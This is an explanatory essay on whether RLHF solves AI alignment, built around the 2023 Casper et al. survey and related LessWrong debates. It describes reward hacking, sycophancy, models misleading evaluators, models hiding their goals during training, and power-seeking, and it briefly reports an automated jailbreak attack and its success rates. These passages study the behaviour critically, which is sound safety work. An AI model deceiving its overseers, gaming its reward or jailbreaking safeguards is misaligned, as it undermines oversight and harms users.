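# Did RLHF solve alignment? The claim and the 2023 survey by Casper and coauthors

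## How RLHF works and why some say it solves alignment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. People compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the system to score well on those predictions. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the method in its present form in 2017. By 2023 it had become the usual way to turn a language model that only continues text into a chatbot that answers questions and refuses some requests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used it.

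AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it, even when nobody can check what it does. Chatbots trained with RLHF were helpful and mostly polite, and some people took this as a sign that the method solves alignment, or most of it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argued against this view in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sorted the method's problems into ones that better practice could fix and ones that RLHF cannot overcome.

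### The three steps

RLHF starts from a model that already works to some extent, usually a language model trained on a large amount of web text. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy".

Developers first collect comparisons by sampling outputs from the policy, showing an evaluator two of them, and asking which is better. The care taken varies a lot. For WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using web searches, contractors worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial, and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Other experiments have used much quicker judgments.

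Nobody can afford to have a person judge every output that the policy produces during training. The second step therefore puts a model in the evaluators' place. This reward model takes an output and returns a number, and developers fit it on the assumption that the gap between two scores fixes how likely a person is to prefer one output to the other:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

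Here $r(a)$ is the score of output $a$, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a high reward means that people would probably pick this output over the others, not that it is good in any absolute sense.

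Developers fit the scores by adjusting the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Each time a person chose $a$ over $b$, the reward model incurs a loss of $-\log \sigma(r(a) - r(b))$. The loss is about 0.13 if the model scored $a$ two points above $b$ and about 2.1 if it scored $b$ two points above $a$, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes. Casper and colleagues describe this kind of loss, called cross-entropy loss, as suitable for pairwise comparisons. The formula has no term for why the person preferred $a$, so an answer's score goes up whether the person chose it because it was accurate or because it sounded confident.

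In the third step, developers train the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high scores more likely and outputs with low scores less likely. The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\,r(x)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The policy in training is $\pi$ and the starting model is $\pi_0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from outputs that resemble the starting model's. Its scores are unreliable for very different outputs, so a policy trained to maximize them can end up producing bad text that scores highly.

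The policy that would maximize this objective exactly is $\pi^*(x)$, which is proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them two points higher, the ideal policy gives that answer about 7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times as often when $\beta = 0.5$. This holds whether the two points reflect a better answer or an error in the reward model, which is why much of the dispute is about the quality of $r$. In practice, developers repeat the steps, collecting new comparisons on the changed policy's outputs.

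Casper and colleagues reserve the name RLHF for methods that combine human feedback, a reward model that imitates that feedback, and a policy optimized against the reward model. This strict sense excludes methods in which a model judges the outputs against written principles (AI feedback) or a program checks the answer (verifiable rewards). Many writers use "RLHF" more loosely, to mean whatever companies currently do to make their models behave, so a claim about RLHF can be true in one sense and false in the other.

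### What "solving alignment" would take

Training has to meet two requirements. First, the training signal must reward what people actually want, which is called outer alignment. Second, the model must learn to pursue that goal rather than another that earned the same scores on the training examples. Failures of the second kind are called misgeneralization. RLHF addresses the first requirement directly, but addresses the second only through behavior that evaluators see.

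For work that people can check, the standard is that a model should do what its users and developers want on unusual requests as well as common ones, should not flatter or mislead, and should keep to its rules when somebody tries to talk it out of them. When it fails, people can notice and collect more feedback. The models of 2023 did not meet even this standard. Casper and colleagues report that these models leaked private information, made things up, and gave way to users who set out to subvert their restrictions.

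RLHF is less reliable when people cannot check a model's work. In 2023, the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the example of a future model that helps to run a business and proposes a very complicated series of actions, with computer code to carry them out. If evaluators cannot tell whether such a plan would break any laws, their preference between two plans carries no information about legality, but the reward model will still fit those preferences and return a score. More comparisons from the same evaluators won't help. A solution would need either a source of judgments more reliable than unaided people or good grounds to trust that a model that behaves well on checkable work also behaves well on the rest. The problem can affect present models too, since the same model may write an email that anyone can judge and a program that hardly anyone could audit.

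### Most of outer alignment, or easy to control

None of the people whose views follow has said outright that RLHF solved alignment. Their claims are weaker, and they differ from one another.

The narrowest version of the claim is that RLHF solves most of outer alignment. Supporters argue that nobody can write down a formula for what people value, and that a capable optimizer will sacrifice whatever the formula leaves out. With RLHF, nobody has to write the formula. Programmers struggled to specify a good backflip for a simulated robot, but people know one when they see it, and their comparisons were enough to train the robot to do one. The same goes for a fair summary or a tactful reply. Casper and colleagues accept much of this. They say RLHF lets people communicate goals without specifying a reward by hand, and can reduce reward hacking (scoring well on the signal without doing what it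 was meant to measure) compared with hand-written rewards. Judging an output is also often easier than demonstrating a good one.

In late 2022, a participant on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate over AI risk, estimated that RLHF solves 80% of the problems of outer alignment. The same person listed exceptions: tasks where humans don't know the right thing to do, and outputs that win approval by fooling the evaluator. The first exception is the case where people cannot check the work. So the 80% makes sense as a count of problems, but it is a poor measure of how much of the danger RLHF removes.

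Critics in that discussion did not consider RLHF an advance. They pointed out that a human with a reward button is about the oldest idea in reinforcement learning, and that people had used that setup for a decade to explain why outer alignment is hard. One defender replied with a more useful standard, that a reward function is progress if it can withstand more optimization before the results go wrong. By that measure, RLHF beats the hand-written rewards that researchers had used for Atari games or StarCraft. The defender left open whether RLHF's rewards are anywhere near good enough to train systems that could take over most alignment research.

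Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a broader claim in their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%. Their argument relies less on human feedback than on developers' access to the model. Parents and schools shape a child from outside, with rewards and examples, and get unreliable results, whereas developers can read and change every weight of a neural network, choose all its training data, reset it, and run the same experiment thousands of times. If a model were secretly planning murder, Belrose and Pope argue, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) would tend to dismantle the circuitry behind the plot and repurpose it to improve performance. They add that human values must be fairly simple, because children pick them up within a few years. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024), Pope calls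 AI "a lot easier to control than people are" and worries more about how people will use such an obedient tool, including for censorship.

The murder-plot argument is the crux, and Mikhail Samin disputed it in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023). He argued that gradient descent makes a network better at earning a high score, and that a capable model with a goal unrelated to human welfare will score well if it understands that it must do so for now. Training then won't select against the goal, because the goal doesn't lower the score. Samin also argued that a smart system may understand human values perfectly and still not act on them. Belrose and Pope's argument requires a hidden goal to lower performance enough for training to remove it, while Samin's requires the effect to be close to zero. Neither side had a measurement of that effect for a highly capable model.

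Steven Byrnes (2023) gave a different reply in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, arguing that even an easy technical solution protects nobody if some developers don't use it, and Byrnes expects that some won't. Byrnes also thinks the essay applies only to AI trained much like current language models. For such systems, Byrnes found many of the optimistic points plausible, and many pessimistic ones too. Belrose rejected the restriction, answering that the arguments hold for almost any system that developers align by optimizing its weights directly. Belrose's answer shows that the essay depends little on RLHF in the strict sense, so someone could accept all of it and still think that human comparisons are a poor training signal.

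### Bentham's Bulldog, Harms and the word "RLHF"

The version closest to the slogan comes from a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. *IABIED Book Review* sets out this thesis and the main objections to it. Bentham's Bulldog disagreed with the book and gave a 70% chance that there would be no catastrophic misalignment "by default", if developers "just do RLHF hard enough".

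He argued that RLHF nudges a model toward behavior that people like, as food and shocks train a rat, and that enough nudges in enough environments would probably produce a creature that people like. He found current models nice and friendly, including in the reasoning they write out before they answer. He rejected the book's comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced people who use birth control. He argued that developers, unlike evolution, try to produce good behavior in new surroundings, and that they can punish any move toward taking power much more heavily than other faults.

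The 70% is one factor in a longer calculation. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If they do and RLHF fails, he saw a 70% chance that better methods succeed, then a 60% chance that near-misses lead people to shut the systems down, then a 20% chance that the AI is unable to defeat humanity anyway. Multiplying the chances that each of these goes wrong gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Without the RLHF stage, the result is 8.6%. RLHF therefore cuts his estimate by a factor of a little more than three, and most of his optimism comes from the other factors. He called even 2.6% insane and urged readers to work on alignment, which suggests he didn't think the problem was solved.

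Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, wrote a long reply after talking to him. They agreed on a paraphrase of the RLHF stage that sets a lower bar than what most people would call alignment. Under that paraphrase, the large majority of powerful AIs would pose no existential threat, but they might still be as bad as a human criminal, destabilize the world economy, or drive 3% of people insane.

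Harms first disputed the evidence, saying that Microsoft's Sydney and xAI's Grok had behaved antisocially and that OpenAI's GPT-4o had started flattering users as a direct result of training on human approval. In private, Bentham's Bulldog partly conceded, saying that the models weren't so much nice as "not agentic", in effect too passive to do harm. Many people who expect RLHF to fail also expect it to look fine until models reach some higher level of capability, so its looking fine now should not change their minds much. In a later LessWrong debate, one participant counted the surprisingly broad good behavior of recent models as about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds, which seems a fair estimate.

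The reply objects mainly to the training signal. Harms argues that intense RLHF "basically can't produce alignment", because an aligned system would sometimes refuse to go along with what people prefer. If slaveholders had used RLHF, their AI would have learned to argue for slavery. When evaluators want to hear something untrue, training pushes the model to say it, which is called sycophancy. Harms describes this as overfitting, and divides what the model wrongly learns into noise, which comes from having too little data, and biases, which come from how people collected the data. Applying RLHF "hard enough" therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because more feedback averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the evaluators share, and harder optimization makes that bias worse.

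Another commenter, 1a3orn, then objected that the reply had the wrong target. Bentham's Bulldog had defined misalignment by default as what would happen if someone built a superintelligence with roughly current methods, and had added "RLHF" in brackets as a label. On this reading, he meant current training methods in general. 1a3orn added that no leading lab still relied on RLHF in the old sense, so a critic had to address the best methods in use. Harms accepted the point and added a note to the essay saying that much of the section on alignment by default "may fall flat" if 1a3orn was right. Others thought Harms had conceded too much, because the review does not consistently use "RLHF" in the broad sense.

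They have a case. The definition is wide, but the picture of a rat that learns from approval and punishment fits the strict sense best. Harms's objection holds in that sense, because a reward model fitted to what people approve of inherits what they wrongly approve of. The objection needs a new form for the loose sense, because training on written principles does not have to follow every evaluator's taste. Written principles can also be wrong, as principles written by slaveholders could have been, and Harms had already asked how anyone would know that the ones given to Anthropic's Claude get morality right. 1a3orn replied that an AI need not have settled all of ethics, and that one which takes over a person's job does well enough if it is more ethical than the person was.

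### Credit for present models, doubts about stronger ones

Some of the people who developed RLHF never thought it would be enough to solve alignment. Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it against critics who said it was already failing. He argued that unhelpful or untruthful models were mostly failing to predict which answers people would rate highly, and that they were getting better at this as they grew more capable. But in the same comment he called RLHF "obviously inadequate for aligning really powerful models", partly because evaluators will eventually be unable to understand the consequences of what a model proposes. His other reason was that RLHF cannot effectively constrain a model that behaves well in training while it pursues other aims, a possibility Samin also raised against Belrose and Pope.

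Aschenbrenner took much the same view, that RLHF works pretty well for current models but probably won't scale to superhuman ones because it relies on human supervision. He said that people working on the method widely acknowledged this limit. Still, he thought alignment was a solvable machine learning problem. As he understood it, the labs' best plan was to push methods like RLHF as far as they would go, then use AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones. He thought this might well work, but found it embarrassing that there was no better plan.

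## What the 2023 survey argues

Christiano and Aschenbrenner each gave a reason or two why RLHF would stop working on stronger models. Casper and colleagues tried to collect all the known problems in one place. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT and now an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School, led the writing with Xander Davies. Another 25 people contributed and five advised, for a total of 32 authors. In their LessWrong announcement, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, they wrote that the survey covers over 250 papers and focuses on language models. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in July 2023 and published a revised version that December in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

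### How the authors divide the problems

Casper and his coauthors call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They call it tractable if developers could address it within RLHF, for example by choosing evaluators more carefully or using a better training algorithm. The labels depend only on whether a problem can be fully solved within RLHF, not on how much damage it does or how far developers can reduce it. The survey places jailbreaks, which are prompts that get chatbots to break their rules, under a tractable problem, though they were among the most visible failures of 2023.

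The revised version lists 23 problems, 13 tractable and 10 fundamental. Asterisks mark the labels that the authors themselves call marginal.

| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative evaluators who give good feedback; evaluators with harmful biases; evaluators who poison the data; careless mistakes*; evaluators who see less than the policy does; biased data collection | People cannot judge hard tasks well; a model can mislead people; better feedback costs more; richer feedback takes more effort |
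| Reward model | Evaluating the reward model is difficult and expensive | A reward function fits one person's values poorly*; a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society; the reward model misgeneralizes*; optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning is hard to do well; attackers can exploit the policy*; the starting model brings in biases; outputs lose variety | The policy misgeneralizes even if every training reward was correct*; optimal agents tend to seek power |
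| Joint training of both models | Each model shifts the data that the other depends on; developers must trade efficiency against overfitting | None |

Some of the tractable problems are still hard. One is training the reward model and the policy together. If developers fit the reward model only once, on old data, its scores become unreliable as the policy changes. If they keep collecting feedback on the policy's new outputs, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data and features that it underrates disappear. Evaluators can't correct these errors once the policy stops producing alternatives. Casper and coauthors think that updating the two models in step, among other strategies, can reduce this problem.

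All 23 problems concern training. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* that the list leaves out how people interact with the finished system. They argue that no choice of model or algorithm can by itself make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on where people use it and which institutions surround it. If they are right, a developer could solve all 23 problems and still release a dangerous system.

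### When evaluators judge badly

The most damaging argument against the claim that RLHF solves alignment is that people cannot reliably judge what much stronger models do, an argument Christiano and Aschenbrenner also made. Casper and his coauthors conclude that solving this problem would mean no longer using human feedback the way RLHF does.

Casper and coauthors treat missing information as a different and tractable problem, because developers can show evaluators everything the policy observes. In practice, the two problems overlap. An evaluator who can see every line of a large program may still have no idea whether it is safe. They partly concede this when they note that presenting the information in a form people can easily understand may be challenging.

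Casper and coauthors separately list the risk that a model misleads people, which can arise even on easy tasks. Harms's point about shared biases applies here. If evaluators reliably miss a kind of error that makes answers more appealing, training selects for that error.

Testing may not reveal the damage. Developers usually can't compare a reward model with people's true goals, because they would not need a reward model if they had those goals written down. Instead, they train a policy on the reward model and ask people to rate the results. This test relies on human approval, as the training did, so the two tend to fail in the same cases. The authors warn that RLHF calls for special caution because people will struggle to notice many of its failures.

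### What a comparison leaves out

Even evaluators who choose sincerely can produce a misleading reward. In an example from the survey, option A always looks worth 1 to an evaluator. Option B looks worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the evaluator overlooks its value and sees 0. Asked to choose, the evaluator picks A whenever B looks worthless, which is 60% of the time. The reward model's formula matches the difference in scores to that share:

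$$\sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = 0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

So A gets the higher score, even though B is worth at least 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, four times as much as A. If the overlooked cases were as good as the others, B is worth 10. The evaluator's choices show which option won but not by how much, so collecting more of them would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

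Hard optimization magnifies a small lead of 0.41. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the ideal policy gives A about 58 times as often as B if the starting model gave them equally often.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general result behind the example. Siththaranjan and Hadfield-Menell also coauthored the survey. They studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the evaluator is or what the evaluator failed to notice. Assuming unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, they showed that the reward model ranks options by how often each one wins on average against the alternatives, rather than by their average value. They call this win rate the Borda count, after a voting rule.

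As a result, the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are in the pool. Suppose developers add an option C that always looks worth 2. It beats A every time and beats B in 60% of comparisons. On average, A now wins 30% of its comparisons, B wins 40% and C wins 80%. B now ranks above A although neither has changed, and C ranks first although it is worth at most half as much as B.

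The same arithmetic applies when the hidden context is a person's situation. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other information to details about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on all users' preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but students who need the grant to afford college lose a great deal.

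Casper and coauthors argue that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. In the studies they cover, evaluators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard methods treat the remaining disagreement as noise, as if everyone had the same preferences and some evaluators had made mistakes. When preferences actually differ, the majority's preferences prevail. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that evaluators who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes do.

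The example with A and B shows a weakness of pairwise comparisons more than of RLHF as such. The survey's definition of RLHF also allows numerical ratings. If evaluators gave those and developers fitted the averages, B would score at least 4 and A would score 1, which is the right order. But people calibrate ratings poorly, find them more tiring than comparisons and disagree more about them. The survey lists this tradeoff between rich feedback and feedback that is easy to give as a fundamental problem.

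Better modeling can also recover part of what comparisons hide. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the training data, some evaluators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which. The predicted ranges were wider where the two goals conflicted. When the researchers penalized answers with a wide range, the reward models were much less likely to prefer answers that a jailbreak had produced. All of this is still RLHF, and none of it can satisfy two groups that want opposite things from the same answer.

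### Reward hacking and misgeneralization

Even if the evaluators are competent and agree with one another, the reward model will be imperfect, because it learns from a limited number of examples and because people approve of some things that do not benefit them. Optimizing strongly for an imperfect measure tends to produce worse results on the real goal.

Casper and his coauthors also cite theoretical work on reward hacking. Joar Skalse and others showed in 2022 that proxy rewards that can't be hacked are very rare in complex environments, and Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that, under mild conditions, we should expect reward hacking by default. In experiments, Alexander Pan and others found that reward hacking becomes more likely as an agent's capabilities increase.

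The survey's heading states that optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking. The survey later gives a weaker reason for calling this problem fundamental, which is that hacking will always be a possibility if the reward model is imperfect. That possibility could be remote, and fresh feedback and the penalty for drifting from the starting model both reduce the risk. A developer could therefore accept the label and reasonably ask how much hacking remains after these measures, a question the survey does not answer in general.

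The survey's last main argument is that a policy can misgeneralize even if the reward was correct for everything it did in training. Casper and his coauthors cite a scenario in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the mechanism that hands out rewards, instead of what the rewards were for. As long as that mechanism works as intended, the two goals lead to the same behavior, so no score can distinguish them. They lead to different behavior when the system encounters a situation that training did not include. There will always be such situations, because a finite sample cannot cover everything a deployed model may face.

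Samin's reply to Belrose and Pope relied on a similar gap between scoring well and having good goals. But his argument concerned a model that understood what training rewarded and complied to hide its real goals, whereas a policy can misgeneralize without any deception.

### Where the dividing line gives way

In an appendix to the revised version, the authors explain each label in a sentence or two. They say the distinction is soft and call five labels marginal. Some of their reasons would support the opposite label just as well.

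Casper and coauthors classify careless human mistakes as tractable, for instance, although they write that human mistakes can never be fully overcome. They classify the danger that a model misleads people as fundamental for that same reason. Better working conditions reduce careless mistakes, whereas a policy in training keeps finding new ways to get past its evaluators. This difference in how the problems respond to effort could justify the separate labels, but the stated test is whether RLHF can overcome a problem completely. Similarly, they call the cost of evaluating reward models tractable because developers can pay for thorough evaluations, but the cost of good feedback fundamental because good feedback takes more effort. They also label attacks on the policy tractable, while acknowledging that no one has yet been able to guarantee protection against realistic attacks.

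The test can also mislead when no method solves a problem. If a problem is called fundamental because overcoming it would require something other than RLHF, a reader may assume that another method would solve it. The authors explicitly reject that assumption for the diversity problem, calling the label "trivial" and describing the problem as a limitation of AI alignment itself. They compare it with democracy, which also fails to reconcile everyone's preferences but tends to be more acceptable to people than the alternatives. The cost of good feedback applies to any method that relies on human judgment, including training on examples that people write themselves, which the authors say are often harder to gather. Likewise, misgeneralization can affect any system that learns from a finite sample.

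The survey labels ten problems fundamental, but its authors consider three of those labels marginal. Of the other seven problems, one applies to alignment in general and two concern cost. The remaining four are that people cannot judge hard tasks, a model can mislead them, imperfect rewards encourage reward hacking, and optimal agents tend to seek power. The support for the last claim is thin. The appendix gives a single sentence, that power is useful to agents, and the main text adds that a question-answering model would have an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics. The theory is about optimal agents, and a trained network may be far from optimal.

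That leaves a shorter list than the table suggests, but it still defeats the claim that RLHF in the strict sense solves alignment. Human evaluators' inability to judge hard tasks would be enough on its own. The list is weaker as an argument for replacing RLHF. Casper and coauthors' example of problems more or less unique to RLHF is those that come from training the reward model and the policy together, and they label both of these tractable. A developer who dropped RLHF would avoid some of the tractable problems but could still face many of the fundamental ones.

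The July 2023 version of the survey classed misgeneralization by the reward model as tractable and misgeneralization by the policy as fundamental. The revised version classes both as fundamental. This removed an inconsistency, since the appendix justifies the two in almost identical words. *Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey from September 2023, had already repeated the old label before the revision, listing the reward model's misgeneralization among the problems that developers can solve within RLHF.

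The revised version also contains an error that could confuse readers who look up the definition. In the appendix, the authors write that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", but they clearly meant "could not". In the next sentence they recommend avoiding these problems by not using RLHF, or compensating for them with other safety measures, and in the discussion section they write that such problems cannot fully be solved.

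### AI feedback and other safety measures

Developers might avoid the weaknesses of human judges by having a model judge outputs instead. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking outputs with a language model costs a tenth as much as paying people. Casper and his coauthors count AI assistance among the ways to improve feedback, but they doubt that it removes the dependence on people, who wrote the text that the judging model learned from and who control its instructions. They cite two experiments in which people disagreed with the AI's feedback, in up to 10% of cases in one and up to 46% in the other. AI judges can also share weaknesses that people lack, so a single trick can fool all of them.

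The survey's main objection is that AI feedback cannot completely solve alignment, because the AI that gives the feedback must itself be aligned. If it was aligned with feedback from another AI, that AI must be aligned too, so the chain has to start with something other than AI feedback. This is a sound argument against relying on AI feedback alone, but it doesn't rule out starting with a model simple enough for people to check and moving up in small steps, with each model helping to supervise a slightly stronger one. Aschenbrenner described the labs' best plan in similar terms. Whether such a chain would work depends on how errors build up from one step to the next, and the survey leaves this question open.

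Casper and his coauthors conclude that RLHF is useful but does not solve the fundamental challenges of alignment, and that no single method should count as a comprehensive solution. They recommend several layers of protection, including training against adversarial inputs, outside audits and research into how models work internally. The layers help most if they fail in different cases. Three checks that each miss one dangerous output in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their failures were independent, but one in ten if all three missed the same ones. The authors admit that independent failures may be hard to get, because other safety methods share many of RLHF's problems.

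They also want companies to disclose how they use RLHF, at least to auditors. Their list includes how a company selected and trained its evaluators, what kind of feedback it collected, whether it modeled disagreement as noise, how it tested the reward model, and how it plans to catch failures after release. These details would let an outsider check for several of the problems in the table. A reader of the LessWrong announcement asked whether the case for transparency was any stronger for RLHF than for other safety methods. The reply was that the core advantages of transparency weren't unique to RLHF, though some of the items to disclose were.

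The announcement also included a sharper complaint that RLHF had undergone a sort of "capabilities capture", doing more to make models capable than to make them safe. In a summary that September, Casper repeated the observation but added that he and his coauthors did not argue this was good or bad. He also wrote that the longer he studied RLHF, the less sure he was what to make of its use in deployed chatbots. The chatbots' failures could teach developers useful lessons while the stakes were low. But many of those failures had come as a surprise after the companies' own safety evaluations missed them, and Casper thought the companies might not be cautious enough.

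## How LessWrong and Zvi Mowshowitz used the survey

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who then described himself as a junior alignment researcher, posted a long list of RLHF's problems on LessWrong in early 2023, before the survey appeared. He later became one of the survey's coauthors, and the team told LessWrong readers that they had paid particular attention to his post, *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, when they designed the paper.

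Segerie wrote the list partly to clear up his own confusion, because he had once thought RLHF was a fairly good solution to outer alignment. He numbered 20 problems and commented on most of them, often less critically than such a long list would suggest. He expected simple failures, such as chatbots falling for jailbreaks, to fade as models became more capable, though he wasn't very confident of this. He estimated that ChatGPT's feedback data cost about $1 million, a small sum for OpenAI. He thought AI feedback based on written principles might solve every problem that came from relying on people. The last four problems, which concern how to direct a very capable system and whether it would still behave well in new situations, weren't specific to RLHF, since no existing technique solved them.

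One of Segerie's examples came from Christiano. OpenAI had trained a model to write text with positive sentiment, and the model described wedding parties whatever the prompt was. Segerie wasn't sure how much this mattered. The cases he knew of looked to him like problems of repetition, and he said he would worry more if someone showed him a case where training strengthened a tendency that was bad in itself.

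Segerie also borrowed a distinction between "vanilla" RLHF, the narrow use found in ChatGPT, and RLHF "broadly construed", meaning RLHF as one building block in a larger plan. He concluded that vanilla RLHF solves none of the problems on Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, but he left open whether a larger plan could.

In February 2023, critics of the AI labs cited the list as evidence that alignment methods were not working well. Christiano called it a bad citation for that claim because it mainly linked to two failures the critics had already cited and then discussed theoretical limits. His objection also applies to much of the survey, which is better at explaining how RLHF can fail than at measuring how often it does.

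### The survey's reception on LessWrong

The "capabilities capture" complaint in the survey's LessWrong announcement is based on RLHF's original purpose. Christiano had described RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Casper and coauthors thought that developers had not treated it as a first step, and that relying on it without other safety techniques risked "doubling down on flawed approaches".

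Readers liked the survey. One called it probably the best resource on what was wrong with RLHF, and found it odd to have seen mostly short, informal answers about such a common method. Another complained of missing citations, including some to the commenter's own work on learning from descriptions in ordinary language.

### Mowshowitz's reading

A few days after the survey appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz went through it item by item in *AI #23*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter. He called the paper excellent. Where he disagreed, he usually thought a problem was harder to solve than the authors did.

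The survey lists evaluating reward models as difficult and expensive, but tractable. Mowshowitz thought the cost was irrelevant because the tests rely on human approval, just as the training does. He added that nobody knows how to evaluate a reward model for a system smarter than people, even in theory and with almost unlimited resources. He seems right about work that people cannot judge. But more money does help for work with known answers, such as arithmetic or code with good tests, because developers can check whether the reward model prefers the correct output.

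He also doubted that developers could use RLHF to make policies robust to attack. In practice, someone finds an attack that works, and the developers then train the model to resist it. He argued that stopping attacks in advance would require training at least as strong in every respect as the strongest attack.

The same newsletter covered a new attack, in which researchers used open models to automatically generate strings of characters that made a chatbot obey a harmful request when added to it. The strings also worked on closed models, succeeding 87.9% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Mowshowitz took the last figure to mean that details of training matter, and suggested that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on AI feedback, might make such attacks harder. If he is right, developers can do a lot to defend against attacks, but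 partly by using methods that go beyond RLHF in the strict sense.

Mowshowitz noted that even 2.1% is hard to interpret. If only the mildest requests got through, the number is fairly reassuring. If each attempt has a 2.1% chance of working at random, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

The survey also classes loss of variety in a model's outputs as tractable. Mowshowitz doubted this, because people who judge answers one at a time tend to reward the same kind of answer and may dislike the sameness only when they see all the answers together. He thought only very carefully tailored feedback could prevent it, and compared the effect to what school does to children. Segerie had listed the problem among those that might disappear as models grew, but neither writer tested that prediction.

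The survey's first version still listed misgeneralization by the reward model as "tractable", which Mowshowitz doubted. Features such as a confident tone correlate with approval in the training data, so a reward model may learn to score them instead of what people care about. He argued that to avoid this, the model would have to be better than people at distinguishing the preferences they hold from the ones they express. The revised survey also calls this problem fundamental, but there is no evidence that his comments prompted the change.

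### One problem or many

Mowshowitz thought much of the survey restated one problem, that "you get what you optimize for". If evaluators reward an answer that fools them, training produces more answers that fool them. If they can report which answer they prefer but not by how much, the policy never learns which differences matter most. He questioned the term "reward hacking", since a policy that wins approval by any means available is doing what its developers trained it to do. He compared such a policy to a player who makes winning moves that make no sense in the game's story.

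This explains many of the entries, but not misgeneralization by the policy, where the developers optimize for the right thing and get something else. Treating the entries as one problem also hides practical differences. For instance, showing evaluators more information corrects some of their errors but doesn't stop a hostile evaluator from poisoning the data.

Mowshowitz made a more precise objection to the survey's model of human judgment. Researchers commonly assume that an evaluator has consistent preferences and reports them with some random error. The survey traces this approach to the idea of revealed preference in economics, but Mowshowitz pointed out that economists who use it watch what people choose and disregard what they say when asked. An evaluator does choose between two answers, but doesn't have to act on the one chosen. Someone paid to compare two pieces of medical advice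 may prefer the more soothing one, but might choose differently as the patient.

Mowshowitz was most hopeful about feedback in ordinary language, writing that "to the extent there is a way, this is the way". According to the survey, such feedback carries a lot of information but is hard to turn into a reward. Mowshowitz thought a good enough language model could help with that, and said he knew which experiments he would run first. Unlike a comparison between answers, a written comment can explain that an answer sounded good but cited a false source. But the evaluator has to notice the false source first, so written feedback would not solve the problem of work that people cannot judge.

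### The "illusion of safety" and the case against disclosure

Mowshowitz expected both RLHF and Constitutional AI to fail when people needed them most. He wished that improving RLHF were clearly good for the world, but concluded that work on both methods advances capabilities and "could generate the illusion of safety" without offering a path to real alignment. Casper and coauthors were less negative, and recommended improving RLHF and adding other protections. Mowshowitz found many of those protections promising "on the margin" but thought none solved the basic problems.

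Better chatbots create a harmful illusion only if their good behavior makes people less careful. Mowshowitz offered no evidence that it does, but his concern would apply to anyone who inferred from a polite chatbot that stronger systems would also be safe.

Mowshowitz also disagreed with part of the survey's case for transparency. He wanted companies to disclose the results of their training, but feared that disclosing the methods would help competitors build more capable models. He also expected that if companies had to choose procedures that looked good to politicians and regulators, they would concentrate on minor, visible harms and neglect the risk of everyone dying. He called this RLHF "among the humans", with companies learning to please their evaluators. The survey's proposal partly addresses the first worry, because companies could show their methods to auditors without publishing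 them. It does less about the second, because auditors can also reward appearances.

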